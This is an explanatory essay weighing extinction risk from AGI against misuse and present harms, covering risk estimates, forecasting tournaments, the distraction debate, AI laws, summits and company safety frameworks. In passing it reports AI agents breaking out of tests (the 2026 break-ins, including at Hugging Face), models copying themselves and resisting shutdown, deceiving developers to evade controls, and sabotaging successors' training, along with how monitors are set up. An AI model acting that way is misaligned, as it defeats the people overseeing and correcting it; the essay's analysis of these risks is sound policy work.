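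*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories of that year's statement on extinction risk from AI thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to executives who signed and kept developing AI. But a danger ten years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes ten years.

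### If future people count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Maheshwari retells the case in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* If only people alive today count, the first war would kill more than 8 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors might rebuild civilisation, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

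About 130 million babies are born each year. If that rate continued for only 1,000 years, extinction now would prevent 130 billion lives. Including them raises the expected loss from a 0.01% chance of extinction to about 13.8 million lives, which puts AGI first again.

Many people reject this calculation because they think failing to create a person harms nobody. Even those who accept it can't use it to rank AGI above all misuse. Future generations would also lose everything if someone released a pathogen that caused extinction, and they might lose a great deal under a permanent dictatorship, even one that killed few people. Counting future generations therefore raises the priority of preventing any permanent disaster, whatever its cause.

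### Very small probabilities

If the stakes are high enough, even a far-fetched danger can seem to deserve priority. Counting the same future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals an expected loss of 138,000 lives, but nobody can measure whether a chance is one in a million or one in a billion. A government that relied on such numbers could end up following whoever told the most extreme story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Ranking dangers by rough estimates also introduces a bias, because the danger at the top is likely to be one whose probability someone has overestimated.

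In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but replies, like Bengio, that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. He adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed numbers. After the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, NASA managers told investigators that they had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

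Price suggests, as a crude upper limit, that people should accept no more risk of AI wiping out humanity than of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. It is unclear whether a flight would correspond to one model, one year, or the whole future of AI. His principle is also more useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention than for ranking them, since AGI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would all exceed such a low limit.

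The objection is a good reason not to settle policy by guessing how many people will live in the future, but it gives little reason to dismiss the risk from AGI. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would mean 31 million expected deaths among people alive today.

### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared several dangers by estimating the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He discussed these dangers with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

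| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers that people create, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord said each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 30, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, so pandemics could be the greater risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too narrow. It also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. If it includes systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner, some of the 1 in 10 risk he assigns to AI comes from misuse.

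Ord's figures also don't show where effort would help most. He assumed that people would make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thought the total would otherwise be about twice as high, but he did not estimate how much of that reduction would come from work on each risk.

About four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had considered and an extreme response from the climate looked less likely. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the field's money. Such a gap can make extra funding unusually valuable, even for a risk that Ord had ranked far below AI.

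The changes in AI itself were mixed. Ord found it somewhat reassuring that language models were not inherently agents, but expected that people could build powerful agents from them. Companies have since done so, which makes this reassurance much weaker. He also worried that the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons in a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It counted extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for extinction by 2100:

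| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field | Specialists' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The estimates for engineered pathogens happen to match the 0.01% and 1% in the worked comparison. A government's choice of which group to trust could therefore reverse its priorities.

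Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these causes of extinction. They disagreed about whether AI or nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one and AI about 2%, while specialists gave nuclear war 8% and AI 12%. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 38 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 45 million from AI, a small difference given how rough the estimates are.

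The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pathogens and nuclear war as high, so some of the disagreement probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general. That general view affects the size of their estimates more than how they rank the risks.

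Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years.

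### Why the forecasters disagreed

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that over eight weeks the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

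Both groups thought AGI could probably be built, giving a chance of around 90% that by 2100 AI would outthink humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

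The two groups' estimates for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics therefore did not think AI was harmless, though they had less reason to make it a priority now. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

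The participants also looked for questions, answerable before 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The sceptics generally cared more about real demonstrations than theoretical arguments, so the agent break-ins of 2026 should probably have raised their estimates, although escaping from a test is easier than surviving a determined attempt at shutdown.

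By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. But across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. The results therefore don't show whose extinction estimates are better.

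*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared dangers within AI by asking 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. No risk came close to a majority, and the five-year horizon leaves out much of what people fear from AGI.

### The distraction argument

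Some critics think that comparing AGI with other dangers already gives it too much attention. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it. The race, it said, helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. It added that executives and technologists come to dominate the debate, leaving out other communities. It quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as saying that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

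The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. They wanted people to focus on harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy people in the global North tend to set the agenda on existential risk, while people elsewhere bear many of the existing harms.

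In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to ideas rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability, and that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. The history of an idea can't show whether a danger is real. But their point about testing is a reason both to worry about AGI and not to build it.

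According to *AGI Hype*, if governments write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies could profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions on matters such as copyright and transparency. This assumes that rules aimed at AGI would not affect today's products. But limiting the training of large models, or requiring a licence for them, would cost companies money whether or not AGI ever arrived.

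*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps. The argument requires that talk of existential risk causes the hype or the executives' influence, and that these in turn reduce action on present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the hype, because it increased both investment in AI and fear of it. It accepts that executives who promote self-regulation, or abstract talk that explicitly plays down present harms, could distract from those harms.

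### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans, with 1,500 people in Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

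Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This may be a sign of distraction, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

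This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments also can't show what happens after years of such coverage, or whom ministers ask for advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

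*Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* looked for such effects in 2023. After extinction was in the news that spring, the Biden administration issued an executive order that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. But three of the four discussions of risk at that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain concerned existential dangers. The author, who works in AI governance, calls each piece of evidence weak. None of it shows how much money or attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

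Existential warnings may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rose when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention to the risk of extinction, though it is too early to say whether that will last.

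Part of this dispute is about the size of the risks. Moving attention towards AGI is a sensible correction if it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but a waste if the chance is one in a billion. Evidence about headlines and grants can't settle how large the chance is.

### Measures that serve several concerns

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take a more conciliatory view, arguing that work on AI's present problems could help prevent extinction too. Price also wants one community to deal with short-term and long-term risks. Several measures serve more than one concern:

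| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Shows how much they would help an attacker | Shows whether they evade oversight | Can reveal bias and false statements |
| Reporting incidents | Warns other possible victims | Reveals agents that exceed their limits | Reveals repeated errors and unfair decisions |
| Securing computers and model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Protects personal data |

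People still have to decide what to look for with each measure. Testers who spend a month on biological weapons risks won't find out whether a hiring system discriminates, and an incident register limited to disasters won't include wrongful arrests.

A measure that reduces both risks also isn't always the best use of money. Suppose better security would remove 1% of each risk in the worked comparison, AGI and misuse, while specialised alignment research at the same cost would remove 2% of the AGI risk alone. If the chance of extinction is 1%, security prevents 840,000 expected deaths and alignment research 1.64 million. If the chance is 0.01%, security prevents about 28,000 and alignment research about 16,000. Security is a good choice for people who can't agree on the probability, because it is useful in both cases, but someone confident in the higher figure should still prefer alignment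 research.

### Where the concerns conflict

Some measures reduce one danger while increasing another. Companies can catch more attackers by watching what users do, but a government could use the same monitoring against dissidents. Detailed incident reports help defenders and the public but may teach attackers new methods. Slowing AI development gives people more time to solve the control problem but delays medical advances and better defences against pathogens and hackers.

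The conflict is especially clear when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights. Open release lets outside researchers study the model for bias and adapt it to languages and needs that large companies neglect. It also stops a few companies from controlling access, so many people who worry about present harms or concentrated power support it. People who fear engineered pandemics often oppose it because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer can no longer cut off an attacker.

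The first open model with a dangerous new ability could add far more to an attacker's options than later models that only match it. A company that keeps its weights private can publish them later, but it can't recall them once people have made copies. A hundredfold difference in estimates of the danger, like the one for engineered pathogens in the tournament, is a good reason to test such a model thoroughly before releasing it.

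## What governments and companies have put first

Governments and companies have had to make rules without knowing whose estimates of the risks are right. The condition that triggers a rule is a good guide to what its writers feared. That condition might be the arrival of AGI, a named ability, a certain amount of computing power, or actual harm. Harm is the easiest to prove, but a rule triggered by harm takes effect late. Developers know how much computing power they will use to train a model before they start, but the amount is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Named abilities are the most closely tied to the danger, but detecting them requires good tests. A rule triggered by AGI depends on a disputed definition of AGI.

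Hardly any law or policy uses AGI as its trigger. The best-known exception is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which some of Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

### Laws that start with computing power

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to regulating generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a much lower standard than AGI. Developers have extra duties if such a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than that figure suggests, and the European Commission can extend the duties to models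 trained with less computing power.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer with 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. But the threshold becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The new model would fall well below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it and add it.

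These duties mostly don't apply to specialised models. Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed phages, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and can't do a wide range of tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did cover models like this, because it set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for most others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold was a sensible response to the danger from specialised biology models, and the EU has no equivalent.

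EU law requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. People could cause any of the first three by misusing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

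In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the largest general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and companies complained about costs. The order of events is therefore poor evidence that fear of AGI led the EU to put present harms second, though people who think catastrophic risks distract from those harms could cite it.

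California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, which could be the most dangerous.

The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

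- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Binance theft was more than six times the financial threshold, but it would count only if a frontier model had contributed in one of these ways. Fifty deaths are far fewer than most people imagine when they discuss AI catastrophe, so the law covers many events that nobody would call existential.

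Its rules on reporting incidents are narrower. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the developer had to report it. Regulators should want to hear about near misses, but this law may not require companies to report them.

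New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. The legislature's original bill covered critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The signed act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and takes effect in January 2027.

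### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries, together with the EU, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. They defined frontier AI mainly as general-purpose models, but included narrow systems with dangerous abilities. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Their warning therefore did not depend on AGI being built, although many people remember the summit as the high point of official concern about AGI.

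At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved to investment, access and the environment. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain's reason was almost the opposite of Vance's, since it wanted more in it about national security and global governance. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at India's summit in Delhi a year later, alongside others such as skills, science and economic development.

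Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control as well as misuse, although its new name suggested that misuse had become the priority. In November 2026 it was still testing OpenAI's newest models for misalignment.

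The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, does not put either danger first. The 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, such as crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, such as everyday unreliability and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The categories describe how harm happens, so one event can belong to several. For example, if a criminal used an AI agent to break into a bank and the agent malfunctioned and also attacked a hospital, the event would involve both malicious use and a malfunction.

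Official attention returned to loss of control in 2026. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. That tipping point is automated AI research, which could come before AGI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The plan is still a set of principles, and Burnham has indicated that they should come before a British law on AI.

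### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has given more weight to competition and misuse than to loss of control. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, aimed to remove obstacles to building AI but also called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws on AI, arguing that differing state rules would hold companies back. The DNA-screening policy of November 2026 also deals with misuse and applies whether or not an attacker uses AI.

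Other parts of the American government have responded to the events of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including records of safety incidents, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is using its existing powers over unfair or deceptive business practices, so its investigation concerns the companies' conduct and doesn't depend on how general their models are. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, according to Axios. His is one of the few official proposals that depend on an AI's overall intelligence.

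China's official guidance covers both misuse and loss of control. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists people using AI to obtain knowledge about weapons and AI escaping human control among the risks. But China's binding rules have dealt mainly with public chatbots, illegal content and labels for AI-generated material. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so it would do little about misuse of open models that people have already downloaded.

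Despite their rivalry, the American and Chinese governments have a common interest in keeping AI-designed weapons from terrorists. Agreeing to slow research is much harder, because each country would have to give up something it thinks could make it more powerful than the other.

### What companies measure

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that name the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. These include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). OpenAI's framework has two levels of ability, High and Critical.

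| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a second threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to make novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices making known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Enough help for people with low or medium resources to add severe harm |
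| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on them | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of it | High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster AI progress, or the ability to replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

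OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for automated research look similar but could be reached years apart. OpenAI's example of Critical acceleration is a generation of improvement in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the pace of progress doubled, a generation would take ten weeks, which could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Whether each company has reached its own threshold is therefore weak evidence of which is further ahead.

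OpenAI and Anthropic measure biological risk against fixed baselines to guard against small increases in danger adding up from one model to the next. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes that an attacker would otherwise have only the best models of 2023. A model therefore can't count as harmless just because a competitor has already released something equally dangerous.

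The gap in Anthropic's cyberattack row is harder to justify, since the company has published so much evidence of criminals and spies using its models. One explanation is that Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and few cyberattacks are that severe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is broader, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy does cover some of the danger under a separate threshold for misaligned systems that could sabotage important work. Anthropic thinks the most immediate danger of this kind is that a model used inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained or tested.

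OpenAI is more cautious about setting thresholds for loss of control. It sets one only for a danger that meets five conditions: the route to harm is plausible, the relevant ability can be measured, the harm would be severe, the harm wasn't possible with the tools of 2021, and its effects would be immediate or irreparable. The April 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine safeguards only as subjects for research. This approach is reasonable for a company that needs tests it can run before each release, but it means that a danger can lack a threshold because it is hard to measure, even if it would be worse than the dangers that have one.

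### When the thresholds were met

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached Critical, the company's highest cyberattack threshold. OpenAI had not had to deal with that threshold before. Under its framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but allowed other work to continue.

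Weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

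On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. The company released it with stronger safeguards. By November, its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models were also rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most".

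The threshold had real effects, since OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs even though it was in a hurry. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, had also been rated High, below the Critical level. The framework already required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated High, but OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every test in which models could use tools.

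On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended document for investors, ahead of its planned sale of shares, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the document in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

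Anthropic can act before progress doubles, because the policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Progress has doubled if one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the old rate. For example, if computing power and better algorithms together used to make training nine times as effective each year, they would now have to make it 81 times as effective. The policy also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and that further acceleration seems likely.

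Acting on a forecast is sensible, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened. But outsiders, including investors and competitors, can't check this very important judgment. Anthropic has not published which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish its findings with outside review. The policy recommends much stronger protection for the whole industry, including against malicious insiders as senior as a chief executive, but Anthropic does not commit to providing that protection alone.

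Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. An executive said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge had been part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy until February 2026. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

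The current policy still promises a delay, but only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise is unlikely to apply at present. OpenAI has released a model that it rates High for self-improvement, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close.

### Calls to slow down

Four public statements show how the demands have changed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns about powerful technologies, organised the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety organised the second.

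| Statement | What it concerns | What signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The risk of extinction from AI | A global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
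| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Tools that would make it possible to slow development deliberately |

Many company leaders signed the extinction statement partly because it made no specific demands. The 2025 statement went much further by calling for a ban on superintelligence, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would not cover existing models or specialised AI, which answers the complaint that worried researchers want to stop useful technology. But it would have to take effect before a company built a superintelligence, and the signatories did not say which experiments should stop or who would judge whether scientists agreed.

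*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the clearest trigger but makes the most modest request. Its 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that no company was willing to stop alone. As insiders, the signatories probably understand the technology, but employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the list doesn't show how widely the signatories' view is shared.

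The argument became much more public in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which the best models improve. Martin, a former Treasury official, reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin distinguishes this "pacing" from a pause. Many people in the industry think somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible, so they hope to gain enough time for better safeguards without stopping development indefinitely.

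The companies did not slow down straight away. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that progress at his company had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's investor documents that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and noted that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

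Commercial motives surely play a part, but this is not necessarily hypocrisy. Someone can sincerely want every company to slow down and still think it would be a mistake for one company to do so alone.

### The case against slowing down

Anthropic gives the best-known argument against stopping alone, which is that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced systems. This is a good argument against some unilateral pauses, but not against a slowdown that covers everyone. Any company that wants to continue can also use it, and each can regard itself as the careful one.

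A slowdown that covered only American companies could help China catch up. People who most fear authoritarian governments using AI to dominate others have particular reason to object, because losing the lead might increase that danger. An agreement that included China would meet this objection, but it would be hard to negotiate. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is harder to check how chips are being used, because the same chips can serve customers or run AI research.

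If the supply of chips doubled during a year-long pause in large training runs, developers could also start again with a bigger jump than they would otherwise have made. People would then have less chance to learn from intermediate models. Slowing chip production as well would reduce this problem but make the slowdown more expensive.

Delaying advanced AI could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, delaying this benefit by a year would lead to three million more deaths. Preventing extinction would save the 8.2 billion people alive today, so by this measure the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve this, but someone who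 puts it at one in a million could not, because the entire risk would be far smaller than the reduction needed. The 5% is invented, but the comparison shows why people who agree about the benefits of AI can disagree completely about slowing down.

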